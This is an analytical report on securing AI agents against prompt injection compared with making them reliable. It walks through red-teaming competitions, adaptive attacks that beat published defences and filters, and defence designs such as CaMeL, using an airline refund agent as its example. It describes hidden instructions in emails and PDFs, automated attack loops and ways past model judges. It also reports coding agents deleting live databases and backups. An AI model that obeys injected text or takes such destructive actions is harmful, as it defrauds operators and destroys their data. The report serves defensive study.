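The later competition, which Dziemian and colleagues analysed, tested only indirect attacks. It ran for three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models in 41 scenarios. In 18 scenarios the agent used tools such as a shop's or a hospital's software, in 15 it wrote code, and in 8 it operated a computer through its screen. The organisers hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each participant, so a model's reputation could not easily attract or deter attackers.

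Participants successfully attacked every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The scenarios with tools, which are the closest to the airline's agent, had the highest overall success rate, at 4.8%. The number of successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that attackers ran out of ideas.

Claude Opus 4.5 withstood 99.5% of attempts in the competition, but at least one attack worked in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. The researchers later ran all 2,679 successful attacks they had collected against each model, and 2.5% of them worked on Opus 4.5. The model's single-attempt attack success rate was therefore 0.5% in the competition, 2.5% on the collected attacks and 4.7% on Gray Swan's earlier benchmark, a ninefold range. All three are correct, because the rate depends on the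 attacks as well as the model. An operator who compares two models has to check that both faced the same attacks.

Dziemian and colleagues also examined whether more capable models are harder to attack, by comparing attack success rates in the competition with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The correlation was −0.31, so more capable models tended to be slightly more resistant, but with 13 models a correlation of this size could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Among Anthropic's models, the larger ones were more resistant, with attacks succeeding 0.5% of the time on Opus 4.5, 1.0% on Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% on Haiku 4.5. The researchers conclude that the developer's training method matters more than general capability.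 CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* is more cautious, stating that robustness did not correlate uniformly with capability. The results show that an operator can't infer security from a science score, although 13 models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

Attacks that beat the most resistant models often worked on weaker ones too. Those that worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, but none that worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues think such attacks exploit something common to how developers train models to follow instructions. They call for defences in the design of the whole system as well as in the model.

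To prevent misuse, the organisers released only 95 attacks, all of which worked on Qwen but not on any of the closed commercial models. A tester who ran this public set against one of those commercial models would find a success rate near zero and learn almost nothing about that model's security.

The design has weaknesses. The organisers turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning in most cases, so the agents differed slightly from those customers use. A few skilled participants carried out a large share of the successful attacks. Several of the developers whose models were tested sponsored the competition and employ some of the paper's authors, though the attackers did not know whose model they were attacking.

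### Attacks on published defences

The competitions tested models, while *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences, most of which had been reported to keep attack success near zero. Some defend against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get the model to produce what its developer forbids. The research team includes staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Florian Tramèr, one of AgentDojo's creators.

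Their automated attacks all follow the same loop. A program generates candidate texts, tries them on the defended system, scores how close each came to the goal and uses the scores to produce better candidates. For each defence, the researchers chose the version of this loop they thought most likely to work. They also held an online contest with more than 500 participants.

None of the twelve defences held up, and for most of them the success rate exceeded 90%. The largest differences between old and new attacks came from AgentDojo:

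| Kind of defence | Success rate with fixed attacks | Success rate with adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the prompt to stress the user's task (two defences) | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Training the model to ignore injected instructions (Meta SecAlign) | 2% | 96% |

Separate filters, which inspect text for signs of attack, did little better. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four filters and 71% of the time against the fourth.

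Tests of a defence called MELON show how much an attacker gains from knowing how the defence works. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions, since those must have come from the data and not from the user. The automated attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker had not been told that MELON was there, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew exactly how it works. Hiding the design therefore helped a little, but an airline that relied on secrecy would still lose to an attacker of this strength most of the time.

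The attackers in these tests may be stronger than most fraudsters. Nasr and colleagues assumed ample computing power and did not measure how much a successful attack needs. In the tests of filters, the attacking program also received the filter's confidence score, which a fraudster would not see in an airline's reply. The gap between 1% and 95% reflects the number of attempts as well as their quality, because the program can try many texts on a scenario and needs only one to succeed.

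Nasr and colleagues draw their answer from older branches of computer security, where engineers assume that the attacker knows the design and has time. A defence that can be broken with a day's work on rented computers only delays an attacker. The contest gives this view some support, because its participants beat every defence they faced despite having limited information. Together they succeeded in every one of a selected group of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69%, although this compares one program with the combined efforts of several hundred people. Nasr and colleagues grant that filters are worth having, because they stop unsophisticated attackers. Both results are useful to the airline, which will face many unsophisticated attackers and perhaps a few experts.

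A test can prove that a defence is broken, but not that it works. At best, a good result means that capable people tried hard to break the defence and failed, so a report of one should state who they were and how hard they tried. The twelve defences in the study all try to stop the model from being fooled or to detect that it has been, and none limits what an agent can do once it is fooled.

### What developers reported in 2026

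Developers publish some of these measurements in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. As of late May, these cards offered little that could be compared. The news site VentureBeat examined those for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 and Meta's Llama, and only Anthropic's showed how attackers' success rate rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks in one setting, Meta used the AgentDojo benchmark, and Google published no prompt injection results.

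Gray Swan has since developed a more widely shared benchmark for indirect injection with Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI. According to TechFeed, it consists of 1,130 broadly effective attacks in 28 scenarios and replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had come close to a perfect score. Anthropic included results from it in the Claude Opus 5 system card of July 2026, and *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the comparison with other companies' models. *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports Google's results, which are from October. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from SuperAlign's summary of Anthropic's own tests with Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan built.

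| Model | Test, and who published the result | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | Shade, Anthropic | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | Shade, Anthropic | 200 | 78.6% (57.1% with added safeguards) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, writing code | Shade, Anthropic | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic | 1 and 15 | 0.5% and 5.5% |
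| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic | 1 and 15 | 0.2% and 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic | 1 and 15 | 3.1% and 20.0% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic | 15 | 16.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan benchmark, Google | not stated | 0.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gray Swan benchmark, Google | not stated | 0% |

OpenAI's latest figure is the share of attacks blocked, not the share that succeeded. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that on 7 October OpenAI published scores of 97.13% for indirect attacks and 99.99% for direct attacks. This means 2.87% of the indirect attacks succeeded. That result doesn't justify ranking the model above GPT-5.6 Sol or below Claude Opus 5, because OpenAI's test is different from Gray Swan's.

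The improvement on the Gray Swan benchmark is large. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded less often within fifteen attempts than attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol did in one. But the benchmark is a fixed set, and Anthropic helped develop it. Dziemian and colleagues report that developers receive the competition attacks on their own models so they can make those models more robust. Training on these attacks could raise a model's score on similar attacks more than it improves resistance to new ones.

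Where the agent works matters as much as the model. Opus 4.6 resisted 200 attempts when it wrote code, but when it operated a screen, an attack usually succeeded within 200 attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection, the biggest security flaw* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 scenarios. That test used Anthropic's own software, and an airline that runs the same model in its own software would not necessarily get the same protection. The result also doesn't show that attacks never succeed. If each scenario is one independent trial, a true success rate as high as 2.3% would still produce no successes one time in twenty.

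The security company PromptArmor has tested some of the same models with different attacks. Its *FrontierBreach* test inserts attacks based on real incidents into long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and allows five attempts. Attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time on Gemini 4 Carbon, 4.3% on Gemini 4 Argon, 10.0% on Claude Opus 5 and 33.3% on GPT-5.6 Sol. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to look for high rates, and the 2.4% has a margin of error of 2.2 points. Still, some attacks succeeded on Gemini 4 Carbon, whereas none did on Gray Swan's benchmark, and the rate for Opus 5 was five times as high as on that benchmark, even with a third as many attempts. The four models rank in the same order on both tests, so rankings may be more consistent across tests than rates are. Meta's Muse Spark is an exception, because it does better than GPT-5.6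 Sol on Gray Swan's test but, in a slightly later version, worse on PromptArmor's.

There is less data on attackers who persist within one conversation. VentureBeat cites tests of GPT-5.2 by Promptfoo, an independent evaluator, in which jailbreaks succeeded 4.3% of the time at first and 78.5% when the attacker could continue over several turns. OpenAI's system card contained no comparable figure. The tests covered jailbreaks, and injections might behave differently, but the fraudster in the airline example can also continue over several turns.

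Schneier thinks nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. In March, the Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body that leading AI developers support, called prompt injection "currently unsolved" and asked CAISI to support adversarial tests in highly realistic working environments. Some such tests are now under way. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated its injection competition several times in 2026 and is running a three-week public contest against agents in the software that companies ship. On 1 December, Gray Swan (2026) also opened a public tracker that covers indirect injection. The company pays for these evaluations itself and keeps editorial control, but it also sells private evaluations to the developers it ranks.

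## Why neither goal guarantees the other

An agent that rarely makes mistakes can still be easy to attack, and an agent that no outsider can attack can still make mistakes every day. The argument for the first claim is as follows:

1. In ordinary use, a failure happens only as often as its trigger happens to turn up.
2. An attacker chooses the input, and so can supply the trigger on purpose.
3. An attacker also chooses which failure to cause, and can try again after each attempt.
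4. So a low rate of ordinary failure puts no useful limit on what an attacker can make the agent do.

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that accidental failures are fairly stable once engineers have identified them, so enough data gives reasonable estimates of their probability, apart from the occasional "black swan". But attackers keep changing their methods and look for the weakest point, so past attacks are a poor guide to future ones.

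### Averages and worst cases

Let *f*(*x*) be the probability that the agent fails when it receives the input *x*, such as an email with its attachments. Let *D*(*x*) be the share of ordinary inputs that are *x*, and let *A* be the set of inputs an attacker can produce. Then:

ordinary failure rate = the sum of *D*(*x*) × *f*(*x*) over all ordinary inputs

worst-case failure rate = the highest *f*(*x*) for any *x* in *A*

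Reliability concerns average performance, and security concerns worst-case performance. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, drew the same contrast for image classifiers, between average accuracy under common disturbances, such as blur or snow, and the lowest accuracy under small changes tailored to fool the classifier. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, applies the average to services built on language models. Two people can use the same program and experience different reliability because one of them runs into its faults more often. The worst case does not depend on how often faults occur, because a single bad input is enough to establish it.

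The average does limit the worst case for common inputs. Each input contributes *D*(*x*) × *f*(*x*) to the average, so *f*(*x*) cannot exceed the average divided by *D*(*x*). Suppose the airline's agent has an ordinary failure rate of one in a million. If a standard cancellation email makes up 1% of its mail, the agent can fail on that email at most once in 10,000 times. If an email makes up only a millionth of the mail, the limit is 100%, so the agent could fail on it every time. An instruction that no honest customer would ever write doesn't affect the average.

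*AgentCrypt* (2025), a design for agents that handle private data, assumes that the adversary also controls the randomness the model uses to pick its words. The worst case then includes unlucky outputs as well as hostile inputs.

Qi and colleagues describe the same difference in how developers train models. To teach a model to refuse harmful requests, developers collect many examples and reduce the model's average error on them. Training for security is instead a *minimax* problem, in which the developer tries to minimise the largest loss an attacker can cause. A model can do very well on the collected examples and still comply with a harmful request that nobody collected.

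### One failure in a million

Qi and colleagues give the example of a failure that happens by accident one time in a million, but that an attacker who controls the trigger might cause every time. Suppose the airline's agent receives 10,000 emails a day, and one email in a million contains an odd combination of details that makes it refund the full fare to whatever card the email mentions. This would happen about once every 100 days. If each failure costs $300, the airline loses about $1,100 a year and might reasonably decide the fault isn't worth fixing. A fraudster who knows the combination can send it 50 times in one night and take $15,000, or more by choosing expensive tickets.

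The example assumes that the failure depends on what the email contains. The average would be the same if every email had a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, whatever it contained. The fraudster would then gain nothing by choosing the email, and sending 50 emails a night would succeed about once in 20,000 nights. Language-model agents seem much closer to the first case. GPT-5.5's consistency in the Princeton airline tests suggests that its results depended more on the task than on luck. Zhao cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format but not its meaning shifted the accuracy of Llama 2 13B, an older model, by up to 76 percentage points.

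The example also assumes that the fraudster can find the trigger. Someone who sent 300 emails resembling ordinary mail would have only a 0.03% chance of hitting it, so a low error rate protects against blind guessing. But real attackers adapt after each failure, and they can write things that ordinary mail never contains.

The operator can't measure the true worst case, because a test reveals only the worst input that the testers found. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, regularly misses failures before release. So in practice, the operator has to judge security by the highest failure rate among the inputs that the attacker in the threat model could find. Qi and colleagues observe that security researchers tend to dismiss a defence once a single adaptive attack gets past it. That seems too strict for an airline,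 since an attack that takes a specialist three months to develop will deter most people who want a free refund.

Finally, the failure has to benefit the attacker. If the one-in-a-million email only makes the agent reply in Portuguese, the fraudster gains nothing by sending it.

### Which faults to fix first

The same faults can rank in opposite orders under the two goals. Zhao recounts a classic study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults were so obscure that each would cause a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years. An engineer who cares only about reliability should therefore fix the common fault and can leave the 100 obscure ones alone.

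An engineer who cares about security has to worry about the hundred rare faults, because an attacker who learns of one doesn't have to wait 5,000 years for it to occur. Many of them will be useless to an attacker, but the engineer can't tell which ones from how rarely they occur in ordinary use.

### Sealed off and still wrong

An agent can also be secure but unreliable. Suppose the airline stops its agent from reading emails and has it work each night through the airline's own list of cancelled flights, refunding passengers to the cards they paid with. Outsiders can't put text in front of the agent, so their attack success rate is zero. But it still reads 03/04 as 4 March instead of 3 April. Because it always takes the month first, it misreads 132 of the 365 dates in a year as a different valid date. If the cancelled flights fall evenly across the year, it will look up more than a third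 of them under the wrong date until someone notices.

A secure agent can still be unreliable. Security would guarantee reliability if an attacker could send everything that ordinary customers send and any failure counted as a successful attack, because the worst-case failure rate could then never be lower than the ordinary rate. The first condition doesn't hold for the sealed agent, because no outsider can produce its ordinary inputs. The second doesn't hold in security tests, which count only the failures an attacker wanted. An agent that reads email could therefore ignore every injected instruction and pass the test perfectly while routinely misreading dates.

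### Both scores on the same agents

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *LPS-Bench*, tested 13 models as agents with simulated tools on 570 cases. In the benign cases, an honest user makes a vague or flawed request that could lead the agent to do damage. In the adversarial cases, the user tries to steer the agent into harm, for example by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking steps or hiding instructions in a file. A language model judged the full record of each run. These are the shares of runs it judged safe for four of the models:

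| Model | Benign requests | Adversarial requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 58.6% | 95.8% |
| GPT-5 | 38.3% | 31.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 35.3% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.6% | 9.0% |

GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet score within three points of each other on benign requests but 38 points apart on adversarial ones. Claude 4.5 Sonnet resisted nearly all the attacks, yet it acted safely in only 5.9% of the cases where an honest request left something important unspecified. In one benchmark case, a user asks the agent to book theatre tickets for "the product leads" without saying who they are. A safe agent would ask, but most of the agents tested usually guessed.

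The two scores nevertheless have a correlation of about 0.88 across all 13 models, and it is just as high without the Llama and Qwen models, which do badly on both. So a model that handles honest requests well probably resists these attacks better than average, even though the first score doesn't guarantee the second. But *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025), which used different tests, found that models with better outputs were more vulnerable.

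The individual figures deserve some doubt. The researchers picked the benign cases because they were risky, so the scores don't estimate a failure rate in ordinary use, and they used a fixed set of attacks. When Chen and colleagues reran ten selected cases of each of four types, Claude 4.5 Sonnet was safe in 20% of the prompt injection cases, down from 94% in the main test, and in 60% of the ambiguous cases, up from 5.9%. The choice of cases may explain part of these differences, but they are very large.

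### Evidence from image classifiers

Researchers argued about whether the two kinds of failure are connected well before language-model agents existed. They had known since about 2014 that a tiny, carefully computed change to a picture could make a classifier mislabel it. The altered picture is called an *adversarial example*. Classifiers also mislabel pictures degraded by random noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that both kinds of error are forms of the same weakness.

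Their starting point is a simple classifier that separates right from wrong answers with a flat boundary. For such a classifier, the error rate under noise determines how far a picture is from the nearest error:

*d* = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here *d* is the distance to the nearest error, σ is the strength of the noise, μ is the error rate under that noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away. Each small picture in one of the tests consists of 3,072 numbers, and noise of this strength typically moves it by 5.54, more than 20 times as far. Noise is spread over thousands of directions, most of which don't affect the answer, so an attacker can cause an error with a much smaller change by moving the picture only toward the error.

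Real classifiers do not have flat boundaries, but the ones Ford and colleagues tested followed the formula closely. Training a classifier on adversarial examples also reduced its errors under noise, and training it on noise gave it some protection against attacks. This link seems to weaken the argument that neither goal guarantees the other, because it suggests that reducing ordinary errors should also keep attackers out.

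This gives little protection. According to the formula, if the error rate under the same noise falls from 1% to one in a million, the distance to the nearest error rises only from 0.23 to 0.48. The classifier makes errors 10,000 times less often, but an attacker has to change the picture only about twice as much, which is still less than a tenth as much as the noise changes it. Ford and colleagues conclude that a model that makes any errors on randomly corrupted pictures is not secure, so the link they found supports the claim that a low error rate is not enough for security.

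Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a method can fail to make a model secure and still make it more reliable. Attackers had already defeated a defence called adversarial logit pairing, but a classifier trained with it was still about 40% less likely to change its answer when noise, blur or weather effects altered a picture slightly. However, Ford and colleagues tested several other defeated defences, and none of them helped under noise.

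*Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2019) concluded that robustness to attacks and robustness to ordinary disturbances are independent. A classifier trained on ten ordinary disturbances kept 97% of its accuracy under them, compared with 85% for a standard classifier. Against a strong attack by someone who knew its internal workings, it kept 1%, compared with 0% for the standard classifier. Classifiers trained on attacks did no better on average than the standard one under ordinary disturbances.

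The results behind that average vary widely by type of disturbance. Under random noise, one of the attack-trained classifiers kept 95% of its accuracy, compared with 81% for the standard one. When the contrast changed, it kept only 75%, compared with 87% for the standard one. Ford and colleagues also found that training on attacks helped with noise and blur but hurt with fog and contrast. The two studies therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. Whether protection against attack also improves reliability depends on the type of ordinary disturbance.

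Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, found that a classifier with nearly unlimited training data made ordinary errors mostly on borderline pictures that people also find difficult. Adversarial examples, however, existed almost everywhere, including next to easy pictures. When the researchers allowed only changes that kept the pictures realistic, about 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared.

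### What carries over to agents

The formula does not apply to emails, which have no obvious equivalent of random pixel noise or of the distance between two pictures. The attacker also doesn't have to keep the change small, because the agent may act on an email before any person sees it.

Attacks on agents also often succeed for a different reason than attacks on classifiers. An adversarial example exploits a classifier's mistake, whereas prompt injection largely exploits the agent's skill at following written instructions. An agent might handle every honest email correctly because it follows instructions closely, and obey a thief's email for the same reason. This suggests that errors and vulnerability to attack are less closely linked in agents than in classifiers, although the correlation in *LPS-Bench* is a reason not to dismiss the link.

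The reasoning about search does carry over. The rarity of a failure among a vast number of possible inputs offers little protection against someone who is looking for it and can tell when they are getting closer. The result on the defeated defence also has a parallel. Qi and colleagues point out that refusal training and content filters reduce accidental harm from language models, even though jailbreaks get past them. These measures are therefore still useful for preventing accidents, although they don't make a model secure against attackers.

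### Do accidental failures have stable rates?

Qi and colleagues' contrast between stable accidents and changeable attackers is doubtful for agents. According to Zhao, a reliability estimate holds only for the configuration tested, including the model, its instructions, the documents it retrieves and its filters. Any of these can change within weeks. Zhao cites Chen and others, who found that ChatGPT's behaviour differed substantially between versions only months apart.

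The share of correct answers also depends on the mix of requests. In an earlier study that Zhao describes, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user who drew nine questions in ten from the first set would get correct answers about 87% of the time, and a user with the opposite mix about 59% of the time.

A change of this kind can make accidents as frequent as attacks. Suppose a travel agency redesigns its confirmation emails, and the new design happens to contain the trigger that previously appeared in one in a million of the airline's emails. If the agency's emails make up 1% of the airline's mail, the agent will fail 100 times a day instead of once in 100 days. Failures with a shared cause also make testing less informative. Zhao warns that 2,000 related test results can contain far less information than 2,000 independent ones.

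A reliable agent still isn't necessarily secure, since an error rate that may change next week is an even worse basis for a promise about attackers. But accidents are less predictable than the contrast with attacks implies. The travel agency, though, hit the weak spot by chance, and its next redesign may just as well remove the trigger. The airline can also test again after each change, and Zhao proposes that every reliability claim should state which changes require this. An attacker, however, looks for the weak spot deliberately and can keep using it.

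Zhao says that reliability claims do not replace separate arguments about security. In his example, a company accepts a billing assistant only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of conversations end in a serious failure. The airline's agent could meet that standard even on a day when a fraudster sent 50 of the 10,000 emails it received and all 50 attacks succeeded.

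## Which defences work against error and which against attack

Most defences against error rely on mistakes being rare, scattered or easy to reverse. An attacker can choose inputs and actions for which none of this is true. Defences against attack mostly control whose text can influence the agent, which doesn't help when the agent misreads a date in an honest email. Some controls, such as limits on access, serve both goals, but an operator has to set them differently for each.

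### Voting

Suppose the airline runs its agent three times on every refund email. Each run only proposes a refund (a booking, an amount and a card), and separate software pays if at least two proposals match. If each run errs with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the wrong runs all make the same mistake, then:

chance of a wrong majority = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

The first term is the chance that exactly two runs err, and the second is the chance that all three do. If each run errs 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time.

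If a thief sends an email with a hidden instruction, all three runs read it. If the instruction works on each run with a probability of 90%, the same formula gives a wrong majority 97% of the time, so voting makes the attack more likely to succeed. Voting reduces an attack's success rate only if the instruction works less than half the time. For an instruction that works 20% of the time, the rate falls to about 10%. But a thief who sends ten such emails still has a 67% chance of at least one refund, compared with 89% without voting, and will look for wording that works more often.

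Ordinary errors may not be independent either. An agent that always takes the month first will misread 3 April, written 03/04, as 4 March in all three runs, so voting won't correct the error. The Princeton airline results for GPT-5.5 suggest that repeated errors matter a lot. With an accuracy of 79.5% and independent errors, a vote of three would be right 89% of the time. If the group ran each task three times, as its figures imply, at least two runs were right on either 21 or 19 of the 26 tasks (81% or 73%). Voting would therefore have helped very little or made the results worse.

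Disagreement between runs is more useful, because the airline can send those cases to its staff. GPT-5.5's runs disagreed on five tasks. All three runs failed on two or three other tasks, and comparing them might have revealed nothing.

Using three different models would probably help against both error and attack, since they are less likely to share a weakness. But in the injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, attacks that beat the most resistant model often worked on the others too.

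SecInfer, a defence against injection, also uses repeated sampling. According to *ToolFence* (2026), it generates five candidate paths with some randomness, which raises the chance of finding an action that follows the user's task. If an injection takes over each path independently 90% of the time, it takes over all five 59% of the time. In the remaining cases, the software still has to identify a clean path.

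### Checks, escalation and undo

Before a refund is paid, ordinary software can check the booking record to confirm that the airline cancelled the flight on that date, that the amount doesn't exceed the fare, and that the booking hasn't already been refunded. The last check is useful because recovery mechanisms can repeat an action, as *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out. If the payment system times out after paying, the agent may try again and pay twice.

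Honest mistakes rarely satisfy all these conditions, but an attacker can look for values that do, like the thief who copied a name and reference from a boarding pass. A check stops an attacker only if it tests something the attacker can't supply, such as whether the money is going back to the card that paid for the ticket. A second language model that reviews the agent's decision may not provide such a test, because it may also read the attacker's text. According to NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, the company's red team routinely found ways around model judges, for example through gradual manipulation.

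Another defence against error is escalation, where the agent passes low-confidence cases to a person. This works to the extent that the agent is less confident in the cases it gets wrong. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.5's discrimination was 0.72, so escalation would catch some of its errors and miss others. A malicious email can break the link between confidence and correctness. An agent that has taken a false refund rule as genuine may report high confidence in applying it, and the attacker can also add a line telling the agent to report high confidence.

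Escalation as a defence against attack should therefore depend on the action. In Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* (2026), specialists from Amazon Web Services and the SANS Institute recommend sending high-impact actions to a person whatever the confidence score. The airline might do this for every refund to a new card.

Staged execution separates proposing an action from carrying it out. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends separate permissions for the two in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026). An agent that manages servers could draft a change, which would then go through the same review as an engineer's. The airline could tell the customer "we will refund your flight of 4 March tomorrow", which gives her a day to correct the date.

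Undo helps after a mistake, as it did in the Replit case, but only if the agent cannot destroy the means of recovery. SC Media's *6 ways teams can leverage zero-trust to manage AI agents* cites an April 2026 case in which a Cursor coding agent running on Claude deleted both the live database and the backups of a company called PocketOS. No attacker was involved in that case either. The guidance from Amazon and SANS calls for keeping backups in storage that the agent's credentials cannot access.

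Undo is much weaker against attack than against error. A customer who gets the wrong refund will usually complain, and the airline can correct it, but a thief will keep quiet and move the money quickly. Nobody can undo a leak of passenger data. A delay can still help if the airline uses it to write to the passenger at the address in the booking, because the thief probably can't read messages sent there.

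### Training and filtering

Developers train models to give the operator's instructions priority over the user's, and both priority over text in a document or web page. The training pairs requests with documents that contain stray commands, and favours responses that carry out the request and ignore the commands. A model trained this way should treat the statement in Tuesday's PDF that "the refund rules have changed" as part of a customer's attachment, with no authority over the airline's policy.

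Other methods leave the model as it is and change what it reads. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes several. Spotlighting marks or encodes outside text to make its origin more obvious to the model, and sandwich prompting repeats the user's task after the outside text. DataFilter is a separate model that compares the task with the outside text and removes anything that looks like an injected instruction. Injection detectors work similarly, but some only raise an alarm or block the text.

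All of these defences depend on how a model has learned to behave, so Peters-Gill and colleagues say they offer no hard guarantee. Adaptive attacks have beaten examples of the main kinds. The defences are still worth using against unsophisticated attackers, but they do little against error. For example, a detector has nothing to find in an honest email with an ambiguous date. Ranking may prevent one kind of error, in which the agent grants an honest customer's request for an exception that the policy forbids.

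### Limits on what one agent combines

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" (2025) limits an unsupervised agent to two of three properties: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Willison blamed the combination of all three for EchoLeak. Amazon and SANS include nearly the same rule in their guidance and claim that it removes most of the risk of such leaks.

The airline's agent needs all three to do its job. A refund to a new card is also a way out, for money instead of data. The airline could divide the work between two agents. The first reads the email and returns a booking reference, a date and a choice from a fixed list of request types. The second has access to bookings and payments but never sees the email. A six-character reference leaves hardly any room for an instruction. But if the first agent passes on a summary in its own words, that summary can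 carry an instruction from the email to the second agent.

The rule also assumes that the designers know which content is untrusted, and they might easily overlook the comment field in the airline's own bookings. The rule does not protect against errors. The sealed-off agent described earlier satisfied it, because the agent read no outside text, but still misread dates.

### CaMeL step by step

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates trusted from untrusted content within a single agent. It builds on a design by Willison that uses two language models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a clear account of how it works. At the airline, the trusted request would be the operator's own instruction to process refund emails under the published policy. CaMeL would then proceed as follows:

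1. A *privileged* model reads the trusted request and the descriptions of the tools, but no emails. It writes a complete plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs information from an email, the interpreter passes the email to a *quarantined* model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as a date, which the interpreter stores without showing it to the privileged model.
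4. The interpreter attaches labels, called capabilities, to every value. They record where the value came from and who may read it. A value that the program computes from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a security policy, which is a short function that looks at the tool, its inputs and their labels, and then allows or blocks the call.

A simplified plan for the airline might look like this, where `extract` calls the quarantined model:

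```
request = extract(email, ["booking_ref", "flight_date"])
booking = look_up(request.booking_ref)
if booking.cancelled and booking.flight_date == request.flight_date:
    refund(booking, amount=booking.fare, card=booking.original_card)
```

Tuesday's PDF contains an instruction to send the full fare to a new card. Even if this instruction manipulates the quarantined model, it can only return a reference and a date, and the plan has no step that pays a new card. Researchers call this protection *control-flow integrity*, because outside text cannot add steps to the plan. It does not protect the values that the steps use, so CaMeL also needs labels and policies. If the privileged model had written a plan that took the card number from the email, a policy could block the payment because the number's label would show where it came from.

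CaMeL assumes the original request is trustworthy. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, object that phishing can get malicious text into a request too. The assumption is reasonable for an employee's assistant, but the airline's requests come from strangers. If the airline treats each email as the trusted request, it loses the protection entirely. If it treats emails as data, the privileged model has to write the plan without knowing what the customer wants, so the plan needs a branch for each kind of request. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, note that such designs have fundamental difficulties when the untrusted data specifies which steps to take.

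### What CaMeL gains and what it costs

Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, later reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, with the security policies on and off. They repeated each task three times and ran attacks separately.

| CaMeL on the banking tasks | Model | Tasks completed without attack | Attack runs resisted |
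|---|---|---|---|
| Policies off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 239 of 240 |
| Policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 378 of 382 |
| Policies on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 231 of 231 |
| Policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 357 of 357 |

On its own, separating the two models stopped about 99% of the attacks. The policies stopped the rest, but about 30% of the tasks no longer worked. The completion rates have margins of error above 20 points, because there are only 16 tasks, and some of the attack runs did not finish.

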